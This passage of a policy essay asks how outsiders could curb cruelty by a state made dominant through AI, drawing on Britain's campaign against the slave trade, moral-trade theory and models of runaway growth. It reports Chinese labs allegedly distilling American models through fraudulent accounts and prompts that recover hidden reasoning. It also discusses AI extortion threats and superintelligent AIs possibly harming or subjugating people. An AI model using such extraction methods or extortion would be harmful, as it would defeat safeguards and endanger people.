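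Refusing to service machines may come closer to this than refusing to sell new ones. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would stop foreign companies from maintaining the immersion machines they have already sold to China's main chipmakers. These machines make every advanced Chinese chip. The chipmakers have prepared by hiring independent engineers and collecting second-hand parts, so the machines would probably not all stop at once. The bill is meant to hold back Chinese chipmaking rather than to get China to close its detention camps.

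Losing growth could still be serious for a ruler with a strong rival. If a chip shortage let the rival pull far ahead, the ruler might eventually be unable to defend himself, and he could decide that a few thousand prisoners were not worth the risk. His suppliers would then have leverage, but only because he feared the rival. A ruler without such a rival could wait until his own factories were able to make the chips.

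A hegemon might also try to seize the suppliers. Lithography would be harder to steal than an alloy, because an army could capture ASML's headquarters and still lack its thousands of suppliers and the cooperation of its engineers. ASML can also reportedly disable some of its machines remotely. The hegemon would do better to leave the factories alone and threaten the governments that control their exports. Those governments might then find it safer to keep allowing sales, whatever he did with the chips.

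## Britain's campaign against the slave trade: paying and forcing others to stop

A power strong enough to frighten its suppliers could also use its strength to stop cruelty in other countries, as Britain tried to do in the nineteenth century. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, and over the next sixty years it bribed, pressured and sometimes attacked other countries to make them give up theirs. After 1815 no other navy could challenge Britain's, though it was not quite a hegemon, because the other powers together could have beaten it on land.

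Britain also had more to lose than any other country. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape report that British ships carried 52% of the enslaved people transported between 1791 and 1805. British colonies, which relied on enslaved workers, grew 55% of the world's sugar. Kaufmann and Pape chose to study the campaign because they think it was the most expensive international moral effort in modern history.

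### Treaties, patrols and courts

In peacetime, a British warship had no right to stop a foreign merchant ship. Britain therefore needed a treaty with each seafaring country, and a slave trader could escape by flying the flag of a country that had not signed.

Britain partly bought two of its first treaties against the slave trade. In 1815 it paid Portugal £300,000 for ships the Royal Navy had seized and wrote off the rest of a £600,000 loan, and Portugal banned the trade north of the equator. In 1817 Spain accepted £400,000 to ban the trade north of the equator immediately and everywhere in 1820. King Ferdinand VII put the money towards Russian warships, and planters in Spanish Cuba went on buying people from Africa.

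In 1817 both countries also agreed to let British patrols search their ships, and to set up joint courts in places such as Freetown and Havana to try captured ships. Each court had a British judge and a foreign one. If they disagreed, they drew lots to choose which country's arbitrator would settle the case. Over the following decades, these courts freed nearly 80,000 people.

At first, though, they could condemn a ship only if it had carried captives. A slaver waiting off the coast with shackles and cooking pots for four hundred people could not be condemned, and a captain chased by a patrol had a reason to throw his captives into the sea. In 1835 Spain agreed that such equipment was sufficient proof.

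The navy kept fewer than ten ships off West Africa before 1835 and about thirty from 1844. Over the whole campaign, it seized about 1,600 slave ships and freed about 150,000 people. Many of them were still not fully free, because officials in Sierra Leone bound some to local employers, enlisted others in the army and sent thousands to the Caribbean as contract labourers.

Meanwhile the trade continued. Kaufmann and Pape put it at 2.1 million people from 1811 to 1850, an average of 525,000 a decade, compared with 771,000 in the 1790s. In the late 1840s, after four decades of British effort, traders were still shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, almost as many as at the peak in the 1780s.

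### Force against weak countries

Britain eventually used force without other governments' consent. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without a treaty, and three years later Portugal signed one that satisfied Britain. In 1845 Brazil announced that it would withdraw from its treaty with Britain, and Parliament passed a similar law against Brazilian ships. In June 1850, British warships entered Brazil's harbours, burned slave ships and chased traders inland.

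That September, the Brazilian government passed a law against the trade and enforced it. Arrivals of enslaved people fell from about 54,000 in 1849 to about 3,000 in 1851. Brazilian politicians had their own reasons to act, including planters' large debts to slave dealers and a yellow fever epidemic that many people blamed on slave ships. But officials had mostly ignored an 1831 ban on the trade for two decades, so the warships were probably the deciding factor.

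Britain was much more careful with countries that could hurt it. In 1841 it claimed a right to check whether ships flying the American flag were really American, then backed down when the United States objected. In 1845 it had to suspend a search agreement with France because of French anger. In 1858 it began stopping suspected slavers near Cuba, but gave up again because it feared the Americans would seize the island. The United States agreed to searches only in 1862, when Lincoln's government was at war with the slave states and wanted British goodwill. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade, and independent French and American decisions with ending the rest.

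Britain also had very little success on land. In 1840 it sent a committed abolitionist, David Turnbull, to Havana as consul, where he pressed the authorities to register enslaved people so that the court could identify and free recent arrivals. A slave revolt and a savage crackdown followed in 1844, and a law of 1845 forbade officials to search plantations for illegally imported captives. Cuba imported its last captives in the 1860s but kept slavery until 1886. Brazil kept it until 1888, and after 1850 its dealers sold many people from the north of the country to coffee planters in the south.

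Britain could attack the slave trade because the victims had to cross an ocean that its navy controlled. Once they were on a foreign plantation, they were as hard to help as any other subjects of a foreign government. For internal cruelty, this is the most important limit on what Britain achieved. If AI systems turn out to be able to suffer, a ruler who mistreated them could copy new ones inside his own data centres, leaving no shipments for an outside power to intercept.

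### What the campaign cost

About 5,000 British people died in the campaign, mostly sailors killed by tropical diseases. Kaufmann and Pape estimate its economic cost at 1.78% of national income a year for sixty years. By comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23% of national income between 1975 and 1996.

| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
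| Navy, courts and diplomacy | 0.05% |
| Compensation to British slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trading and supplies for it | 0.55% |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |

These items actually add up to 1.95%, or 1.78% without the exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the slave trade. Either way, most of the cost was business that Britain gave up when it stopped trading and using slaves itself, and that part depends on a guess about how much the business would have grown. Patrolling the Atlantic and pressing other governments cost only 0.05%, so a dominant navy could police its neighbours quite cheaply once its own country had accepted the much larger loss.

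The campaign also strained Britain's relations with other powers. The quarrel with France over ship searches helped spoil an alliance, and Britain had war scares with the United States in 1841 and Spain in 1853.

### Why Britain did it

Kaufmann and Pape reject the idea that Britain acted mainly to handicap foreign sugar planters as it had handicapped its own. British colonies' share of world sugar fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850, and their planters did support strong action against foreign slavers. But by the late 1830s, when Britain began to press hardest, the planters had lost their political influence, and most other people in Britain would only have paid more for sugar.

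They think the campaign was mainly a by-product of a religious dispute within Britain. Its core supporters were Protestant Dissenters, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, who worshipped outside the Church of England. Many believed that slavery, the aristocracy and the Church hierarchy were parts of one corrupt system, and that God would punish the country for tolerating it. Some saw the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as the start of that punishment.

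Dissenters made up only about 21% of voters after the electoral reform of 1832, but they voted together and elections were close. When the government proposed in 1841 to end the tax advantage that sugar from British colonies had over slave-grown foreign sugar, 33 of its own MPs deserted it and it fell. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) cites research by Gwee and Tan, which found that principled opposition to slavery was the strongest influence on support for the patrols in parliamentary votes on whether to end them.

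Even this commitment gave way over the price of sugar. Protecting colonial sugar cost consumers more than £5 million a year, and in 1846 Parliament ended the protection. British voters were still paying for the patrols when they began buying cheap slave-grown sugar from Brazil and Cuba, where planters bought more enslaved people to grow it.

Kaufmann and Pape conclude that people may almost never accept large losses purely for the sake of foreigners, and that such campaigns are more likely when supporters also want to reform their own country. One case can't establish this. British governments acted because they needed Dissenters' votes, and if AI meant that a great power's government no longer needed its people, it would also be free to ignore the ones who cared about cruelty abroad.

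### An empire that nobody could search

Foreign criticism sometimes influenced even Britain. In 1816 its navy bombarded Algiers, whose rulers had enslaved European Christians, and secured the release of about 3,000 people. According to *Do ourselves credit and render a lasting service to mankind*, Britain acted to answer moral criticism and to show that its principles were consistent. But it could satisfy those critics by attacking another state.

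No foreign power could protect Britain's subjects the way Britain protected captives on Brazilian ships. After a slave revolt in Jamaica in 1831, planters' militias killed hundreds of Black people. In 1865, while the slave trade to Cuba was still going on, British forces in Jamaica responded to a riot at Morant Bay by killing more than 400 people, flogging about 600 and burning some 1,000 houses. The philosopher John Stuart Mill and other critics in Britain tried and failed to have the governor prosecuted for murder. In India, after the rebellion of 1857, British troops burned villages and tied captured rebels to the mouths of cannon.

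The campaign also helped the empire expand. The navy attacked Lagos, a West African slave port, in 1851, and Britain annexed it ten years later. *Unanticipated consequences of "humanitarian intervention"* (2010) judges that the campaign largely succeeded in the end, but only after corrections that had extremely far-reaching effects. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the same history that liberals should use force sparingly, but admits that the alternatives are unlikely to be easy.

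### Buying restraint

Force worked on Brazil because Brazil was weak. Where the other side can fight back, outsiders might do better to offer money. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) calls a trade moral when it is possible because the parties have different moral views. In one example, Victoria cares about animals and Paul cares about poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor in return, and each thinks the world is better for it. Ord also counts cases in which one side acts on principle and the other just wants the money. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) formalizes the theory and argues that deep moral disagreement can make these bargains possible, though it usually looks like an obstacle to cooperation.

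If one power values ending a cruel practice at 10 and the ruler responsible values continuing it at 2, any payment between 2 and 10 leaves both better off. If the ruler values the practice at 15, no payment would benefit both. King Gezo of Dahomey, in West Africa, turned down British offers in the 1840s because selling captives earned him far more than Britain was prepared to pay.

Britain's largest payment of this kind went to its own slave owners. In 1833 Parliament promised them £20 million, a sum so large that officials expected to raise taxes by 4% for ten years to cover it. The enslaved people got nothing and had to keep working as "apprentices" for the same owners, who treated them no better than before. Campaigners complained that the owners had cheated the country, and in 1838 Parliament ended the apprenticeships early.

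Between 1964 and 1989, West Germany paid East Germany, mostly in goods, to release more than 33,000 political prisoners. This was easier to check, because West Germany could see each prisoner arrive over the border by bus. The usual price per prisoner rose from about 40,000 marks to more than 95,000. The payments did not make East Germany stop imprisoning people, and some West Germans suspected that it was arresting more of them because it was paid so much to release them.

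### Bargains after AGI

In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to make moral trade much easier. People today miss most possible bargains because such deals are hard to find, expensive to arrange and easy to break. After AGI, huge numbers of AI negotiators could search for bargains, and superintelligence might make contracts that neither side could escape.

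Their example closest to internal cruelty concerns digital minds, AI systems that can be harmed. Most people might care little about them, but if treating them well were cheap, the few who did care could pay for it. If kinder treatment lowered the minds' output by 1%, those people would only have to make up that 1%. On a larger scale, one group might take the Milky Way and another every other reachable galaxy, and each could get nearly everything it wanted.

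According to the essay, trade is likely to achieve less when both sides always want more of the same resources, because anything one side gives up is a full loss to it. Another concern in the essay is that if only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them holds the right moral view. There may then be no one who objects to the cruelty and would bargain to end it.

Outside powers would also struggle to pay a self-sufficient ruler to be less cruel, because foreign money is worth little to him if his own AI can make whatever he wants. He might still want territory, a promise that nobody will attack him or a claim to resources in space, but granting these would give a cruel ruler more power.

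### Checking that the cruelty has stopped

Ord says a moral trade needs two kinds of trust. One is "factual trust", which is confidence that the other side is doing what it promised. Where the parties can't rely on each other, he suggests regular checks, penalties, or money that a third party holds and pays out only if both sides comply.

Suppose a third party holds the buyer's payment and refunds it if inspectors catch the ruler cheating. The ruler earns the price minus 2 if he stops the practice. If he secretly continues, he keeps the practice and still collects the price unless he is caught. Stopping is better for him only if the chance of getting caught is more than 2 divided by the price.

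| Price | Buyer's gain if the ruler stops | Ruler's gain if he stops | Detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 | over 67% |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | over 40% |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | over 25% |

A generous price can therefore make up for weak inspections, because the ruler has more to lose if he is caught. But even if the buyer paid the full 10, inspectors would need more than a 20% chance of catching him, which may be hard to achieve inside a closed country.

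Digital minds would be even harder to check on. An inspector could count a prison's inmates and interview them in private, but could not tell from outside a data centre which programs were running. Even with full access to the programs, the inspector would have no agreed test for whether they were suffering. The ruler could copy the victims to another building overnight, or train them to report that they were content. Slave-trade treaties began to work better when courts could condemn a ship just for carrying shackles. An agreement on digital minds might ban some kind of program or hardware, if anyone could identify which kind to ban.

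Ord's second kind is "counterfactual trust", which is confidence that the other side would not have done the same thing without the deal. It worries him more, because contracts can't help with it. A ruler might sell a reform he was going to make anyway, or begin a cruel practice so that someone will pay him to end it. Ord expects this danger to limit itself, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers made things worse. That is probably true of people trading favours over vegetarianism. But a government that has already bought 10,000 prisoners' freedom would find it much harder to stop, because it would have to refuse the families of the next 10,000.

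### Threats to cause suffering

Extortion can look almost the same as a moral trade. Suppose the buyer values the absence of a practice at 10, and a ruler has no interest in the practice and would even lose 1 by carrying it out. The ruler can still threaten to start it and demand 9 to refrain. If the buyer pays, it is 9 worse off than if the ruler had never known about its principles. The more a power is known to care about suffering, the more such a ruler can demand.

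DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* warns that powerful people or AIs might cause suffering on a scale that would matter even compared with the whole long-term future. They might do it out of malice or revenge, or because it helped them get something else. Money won't easily stop those who act from malice or revenge, since someone who wants the suffering for its own sake may value it at more than anyone will pay. Paying those who use suffering to get something else could encourage them.

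Even a few threats, if carried out, could outweigh a great deal of good. Forethought's *Better Futures* supposes that the worst kind of threats use 1% of all resources. If a unit of bad counts the same as a unit of good, the future loses only two percentage points of its value. If bad things count a hundred times as much, the remaining 99% produces 99 units of good against 100 units of bad, so the future is worse than nothing.

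A policy of never paying deters an extortionist only if he believes it. In the example, he gains 9 if the buyer gives in and loses 1 if he carries out the threat, so threatening is worthwhile whenever he puts the chance of payment above 10%. A power that gave in one time in five would still invite threats. If he underestimates its resolve and carries out his threat, real victims suffer.

A law against threats would help, but countries would have to agree on what counts as one. Forethought notes that existing laws on blackmail and duress have never defined threats in a way that rules out every destructive one. For example, if a ruler offers to close a camp in exchange for money, outsiders may not know whether he built it to get that money.

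Tobias Baumann, who writes on suffering risks, has suggested a stranger defence called a surrogate goal. Developers would make an AI object to something harmless, such as a metal sphere of one exact size, as strongly as it objects to suffering. An extortionist could then threaten to make spheres, and nobody would be hurt if the AI refused to give in. But the extortionist would have to believe that the AI really objected to spheres, and a human government could hardly persuade him that it did. DiGiovanni also favours research on designing AI to avoid destructive conflicts, more coordination and better security among AI labs, and political institutions that make compromise easier.

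These dangers lead some writers on suffering risks to doubt that several powers are safer than one. Extortion needs at least two powers, one of which cares about something the other can hurt. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively take the opposite view in a draft paper on a future controlled by superintelligent AIs. If each AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner gives humanity one chance in ten. Among a hundred AIs, about ten would probably be friendly, and people might survive by joining forces with them. They mainly worry that the AIs might fight one another for a long time, with people caught in between.

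Their argument is reasonable when the concern is whether humanity survives and keeps some power. Someone who most wants to prevent extreme suffering will worry about the other ninety AIs, because any of them might hurt people to win concessions from the friendly ten. A single unfriendly AI might neglect or kill people, but it would have nobody to extort. If it were malicious, however, nobody could restrain it.

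The choice therefore depends on whether extortion or unchecked malice is the greater danger, and there is little evidence on either. States and pirates have taken hostages for centuries, but no government is known to have tortured large numbers of its own people mainly to extract money from kinder governments. Forethought says that it has not studied threats closely, and that people hesitate to publish research on them because it might give someone ideas. A dominant power could end extortion by its rivals, since none could safely threaten it, but its own subjects would then depend on the conscience of its leaders, as Jamaicans depended on the conscience of Britain's leaders in 1865.

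## One country outgrowing the rest of the world

Britain's subjects had to rely on their leaders' consciences because no foreign navy could defeat Britain's. A country could also become dominant without fighting anyone if its economy outgrew all the others. Tom Davidson examined this possibility in an August 2025 Forethought essay that he describes as speculative. Foreign governments know how to respond to an invasion, but a country that builds factories on its own land breaks no rule, so they may see no reason to act until it is too strong to resist.

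### A lead that widens

An economy eight times the size of another will still be eight times the size a century later if both grow at the recent pace.

AGI could change this, because output could then buy workers. A rich country today can build another factory, but it can't build the people to run it. If AI could do the mental work and robots the physical work, more output would pay for more workers, who would produce more output. Davidson expects this loop to make growth superexponential, which means that the growth rate itself rises over time. He illustrates it with an equation:

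**Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)**

where

- **Y(t)** is the country's output after t years
- **Y₀** is its output at the start
- **k** sets how strongly the size of an economy speeds up its growth.

In the equation, a country's growth rate equals k times its current output, so a bigger economy grows faster. Suppose k is 0.001, and two countries that neither trade with nor copy each other start with outputs of 60 and 40. At first, the leader grows at 6% a year and the follower at 4%.

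| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The leader reaches 99% about a month later. Soon after that, the equation gives it infinite output, which is impossible, so the model can only describe the years before growth reaches a physical limit. The follower, meanwhile, has almost tripled its output, so its people may be richer than ever even though their country has lost nearly all its weight in the world.

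Davidson explains the same result in terms of time. If one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow at 3% a year, the larger one is about 14 years ahead. If it stays 14 years ahead while growth speeds up until output doubles every two years, its lead will equal seven doublings, making it 128 times the size of the other.

The follower could prevent this by copying the leader. If it learned quickly enough to grow at the same rate, the leader's share would stay at 60%. The follower would have 100 when the leader had 150, and 4,000 when the leader had 6,000.

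### Whether growth would be that fast

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. Published forecasts of AI's effect are far lower than the growth his argument depends on. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report, collects estimates of how much AI will raise American output over ten years. They range from about 1%, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 20–45%, in a Bank for International Settlements paper. Even 45% over a decade adds less than four percentage points to annual growth.

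These estimates assume that AI will replace only some human work, so they aren't really a reply to Davidson. For AI that could do every human task, the Council of Economic Advisers cites a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, in which output grows by 45% a year. Output would then double in a little under two years, about the pace Davidson thinks a country would need to outgrow the rest of the world. The Council treats this case as outside its subject.

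A better reason for doubt is that the slowest step in a process limits the rest. Suppose a power station takes ten months to build, in ten one-month stages, and AI makes nine of them instantaneous. The station would still take a month to build, however much the AI improves. Growth might speed up greatly and then level off.

That would matter a lot, because fast growth alone does not widen a lead. If AGI raised both countries to a steady 45% a year, the leader would keep its 60% indefinitely. Davidson's result requires growth to keep accelerating, and to keep depending on each country's own size, until a modest lead becomes an enormous one.

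### Why the leader needs more than half

Countries trade, so a country's growth also depends on the size of its partners. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with one another, they would form an economy three times as large and would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country, or a bloc whose members trade with one another, needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

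He thinks the United States could reach that level if it led in AGI. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from about 1% to 8%. The United States now produces about a third as much as the rest of the world combined. If that ratio also grew eightfold, to 8 to 3, the country would produce just over 70% of world output. The same calculation gives China two-thirds.

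This is a loose comparison, since Britain's rise took four centuries and ended at 8%. Britain's example shows at least as well how a leader gets overtaken. By 1900 the American economy was larger than Britain's, partly because Americans had adopted British machines.

A bloc could start much closer to the threshold. Davidson gives rounded shares of 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. These add up to 50.5%, so losing any one of them would take the group below half. Including allies he leaves out, such as South Korea, would give the bloc a slightly larger margin.

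Davidson next considers the objection that the leader depends on foreign suppliers. He replies that a break in trade would hurt the others too. If both sides lost two-thirds of their output, the leader would still have more than half of what remained. It could therefore demand a trade deal that spared everyone the loss and preserved its lead.

His reply works only if the two sides suffer about equally. In the example with outputs of 60 and 40, suppose the leader's output falls to a third of its earlier level because it can't make chips, while the others' output falls only to half. Both sides then have 20, and the lead is gone. Suppliers who control something the leader can't replace could therefore do more than delay it, if they acted together and early.

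### How technology would leak

Davidson finds the spread of technology the hardest objection to answer. Followers can buy, steal or imitate what a leader has to discover. Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting methods that already existed. The mere announcement of OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, made similar models much easier for other labs to build. Foreign engineers can also take apart any robot or phone they manage to buy.

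Britain tried to stop this kind of copying in the eighteenth century by banning the export of textile machinery and forbidding skilled textile workers to emigrate. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to New York anyway, having memorized the designs. By the end of 1790 he had spinning machines running in Rhode Island.

A modern government trying to outgrow the rest of the world would also have to restrain its own companies. Each sale abroad makes an American company and the American economy richer, but foreigners learn from it, which reduces America's share of future output. Companies have no reason to care about that share. If the government banned the sales, companies would lose a lot of revenue, perhaps to Chinese competitors, and many Americans would object to impoverishing friendly democracies for the sake of dominance.

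The American government currently restricts chip sales to China, but its Council of Economic Advisers also describes technology exports as a means of establishing American dominance. Exports may well make other countries dependent on American AI, but they also spread it, which a government trying to outgrow the rest of the world would want to prevent.

Davidson thinks two kinds of leader might make the necessary effort. One is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends existing chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. The other is a small group that seizes power in a coup and uses obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy. Nobody inside the country could overrule such a group, so it could forbid any sale that helped foreigners catch up and treat its own people as it liked.

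Davidson also briefly considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. If a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI bought $1 trillion worth of machinery, and the machinery could double itself every month, the company would have $512 trillion worth after nine months, compared with roughly $400 trillion for the rest of the world. Davidson thinks this is unlikely but surprisingly plausible, partly because a company can coordinate its own sales better than a country can.

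### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, answered that Davidson was too worried about copying, because spies, engineers and departing employees pass on ideas at human speed. If the leader's AI made progress a hundred times faster than normal, a six-month lead would equal fifty years of ordinary progress. If foreign engineers took a year to understand a new robot, it would be obsolete by the time they finished. Spies would also learn less, because hardly any human would know the important secrets.

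Kokotajlo concluded that even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world from a six-month lead. He then doubted his own example, because the United States has more than ten times Israel's computing power and would probably catch up fast. He also assumed that nobody would attack the leading country or impose a very strong embargo on it, though these are the things outsiders would be most likely to try.

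Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as discovery, because working from a finished product should be easier than inventing it. Kokotajlo answered that the followers' AI would be much worse when it mattered. By the end of the exchange, they disagreed mainly about how quickly robots and factories could multiply. Davidson expects this growth to take long enough for others to obtain AI nearly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo expects the leader to have most of the world's useful machinery by the time they do.

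### What copying looked like in 2026

The record so far favours Davidson, since Epoch AI measured average lags of only seven months for Chinese models and four for open-weight ones. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 for anyone to download, and it scored between two American models from the previous November on Epoch AI's index.

Chinese companies have managed this with much less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

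SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, describes a cycle in which one lab finds a new method and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. This has happened with large-scale training, reasoning and AI agents. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country would need one of these jumps to be so large, or so useful for making the next one, that the others never caught up.

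*How far behind are open models?* found that public tests understate the lag of open models by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. If that applies to Epoch AI's index, the four-month lag could really be nearly eight months. Some of the difference may be an artefact, though, because testers often run Chinese models through outside providers, whose mistakes can lower the scores.

In May 2026, Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled the best American ones on important tests. Kimi K3 still did far worse than its American rivals on the British and American test of cyberattack ability, so copying had worked better for some skills than for others.

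Distillation is one reason the followers have kept up. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The accusations, summarised in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), are that the companies opened fraudulent accounts, sent requests through resellers that hid where they came from, and switched automatically to another route when an American lab blocked one. Some allegedly also asked a model to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which recovered reasoning the lab had meant to hide.

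The agencies say distillation is the core of how these companies build models. They also say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation methods were becoming more sophisticated. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several reasons. The second view seems more likely, since the Chinese companies also publish original research and train very capable engineers.

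The United States has not found a reliable way to stop Chinese labs from copying American AI models. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese labs had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Lawfare doubted that the White House's April plan would worry those labs. The September advisory proposes that companies secretly give slightly altered answers to customers they suspect. This could spoil a copied model, but it would also give worse answers to innocent customers, who could not tell.

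A more effective defence would be to stop selling access to the best models. Distillation needs a steady supply of answers from the model being copied, and a model that outsiders cannot query provides none. Companies have so far wanted the revenue, but a government in Davidson's coup scenario might not care about it. The lags measured in 2026 come mostly from models that anyone could pay to use, so they are weak evidence of how fast China could copy a model that Americans kept to themselves.

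Distillation is also an imperfect substitute for research. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in April that copied models lack the full abilities of the originals and that copying lets foreign companies strip out safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). So distillation may preserve a balance of power while giving a cruel ruler a capable AI that no longer refuses his orders.

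### A few months' delay

A lag of a few months can be harmless or disastrous, depending on how fast the leader is growing. If the follower from the first example instead copies everything the leader does after a fixed delay of a few months, its output is two-thirds of what the leader's was that many months earlier.

| How the follower copies | Leader's share in year 10 | Year 16 | Year 16.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
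| At once | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Four months late | 61% | 69% | 82% |
| Seven months late | 62% | 74% | 87% |
| Never | 69% | 93% | 98% |

In year 10 the four-month delay hardly matters, so a government could watch its rival for a decade and reasonably conclude that copying worked. In year 16.5 the same delay gives the leader more than four-fifths of all output. Kokotajlo is therefore right that short lags in the past are little reassurance if growth explodes. But if AI also shortened the delay as growth sped up, the leader's share would stay near 60%, as Davidson expects.

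These delays apply to whole economies, but the 2026 figures cover only AI models. A lab can copy a model in months, while China may need until the late 2030s to mass-produce the machines that print the most advanced chips.

### Resources in space

A country that had outgrown the rest of the world could still lose its lead if growth eventually stopped, because others could catch up once it had discovered nearly everything useful. Davidson thinks it could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest could stay dominant even after everyone had the same technology.

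He is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources. Other governments might foresee the attempt and insist on their share. But if the first country to arrive could keep the others out, a modest lead might let it claim almost everything. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the moon or any other body in space as territory, but it would restrain a dominant state only as long as that state chose to obey it.

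### What outsiders could do at 99%

Economic size does not automatically bring control. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can dominate neither, because both have nuclear weapons. A country with 99% of world output would have an economy 99 times the size of all the others combined. That ratio is smaller than the one between the United States and North Korea, so the country would not necessarily be able to dominate them.

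A country that outgrew the rest of the world might come to dominate it if its technology let it find and destroy every foreign missile. According to one reply to Winter-Levy, a country with most of its industry and many of its people in space would also have less to fear from a nuclear attack. Any foreign weapons that survived would keep other countries independent, but a threat to use them over a prison camp would be no more believable than it is between equally powerful countries.

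Outsiders would have far more power before the lead was complete. In the first example, where nobody copies, the leader needs twelve and a half years to go from 60% of output to 75%, about three more to reach 90%, and less than one more to reach 99%. For most of that time the others could withhold machines and raw materials, combine their own economies, or sabotage the leader's AI projects.

They would also have the least reason to act then, because they would be giving up valuable trade to prevent cruelty that might never happen, under a ruler who might not yet be in office. Acting then could also start a war. The papers collected by Perry World House differ on whether the period before AGI or the race itself is more dangerous, and an early embargo would add to the tension in either period.

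Less drastically, other countries could use those years to seek commitments from the leader. They could offer continued trade, or agree to its claims in space, in return for legal protections for everyone under its control. But they could not punish it for breaking its word once it had 99% of output, so its promises would have to be hard to undo. For example, foreign inspectors might help train the AI that runs its police to refuse orders to torture or massacre. A later ruler could retrain that AI unless several independent people had to approve the change, and then the protection would depend on those people. Davidson suggests that advanced AI might let countries bind themselves permanently, but nobody has shown how.

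Paying the dominant state to treat its people less cruelly would be almost useless. Even if all other countries gave it everything they produced in a year, its income that year would rise by only about 1%.

So if the missiles failed, nobody acted in time and no earlier promise held, outsiders could not force such a state to do anything.

### Persuasion without leverage

Outside powers might still be able to persuade such a state. They can compel a ruler only if they can take something from him or deny him something he needs, but persuasion only requires reaching someone who can change the policy and would want to after hearing them.

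A ruler with this much wealth could easily afford to act on even a slight preference for decency. In the example, the leading country has an output of 6,000 and could spend 1% of it, or 60, on better treatment for the people or AI systems it had abused. That is about half of everything the rest of the world produces. But the ruler would also lose nothing by ignoring his critics, so their success would depend entirely on what he already cared about.

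American officials in the 1950s paid attention to Greek and Dutch critics partly because they wanted Greece and the Netherlands as allies. A state with 99% of world output would have little use for allies. Foreign critics could then restrain it only through shame, which did little to reform the kings of Gibbon's Europe. A ruler who craved admiration could also get it more easily from his own AI systems than from foreigners.

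Persuasion would be most likely to work if the dominant state were a democracy. Foreigners could publish victims' testimony there, and some voters would campaign against the cruelty, as Dissenters in Britain campaigned against the slave trade. A small group that had seized power would be much harder to reach, especially if AI systems controlled what its members read. The dominant state could also use its better AI to persuade foreigners that the testimony was false.

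Outsiders might do better to ask a ruler to let victims leave than to ask for reform. A ruler who had no use for a minority might let its members go, though one who enjoyed their suffering would refuse. The rest of the world would be nearly three times as rich as when the race began, so it could afford to take them in. AI systems would be harder to rescue, even from an indifferent ruler, because he could send a copy abroad and keep the original.

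## A dominant coalition of democracies: whether members can check one another

If one country outgrew the rest of the world, foreigners could do little more than ask it to treat its people decently. Several writers therefore prefer a group of democracies to lead in AI. The members would need one another, at least at first, and might be able to restrain any member that turned cruel.

### Amodei's terms of membership

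Amodei proposed such a coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He compares powerful AI to a country of geniuses in a data centre. If that country had 100 million geniuses, 10 million could work on military strategy and another 10 million on new weapons. A country whose AI was three years behind might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He concludes that the most powerful countries should be democracies, or at least have strong protections against repression by AI.

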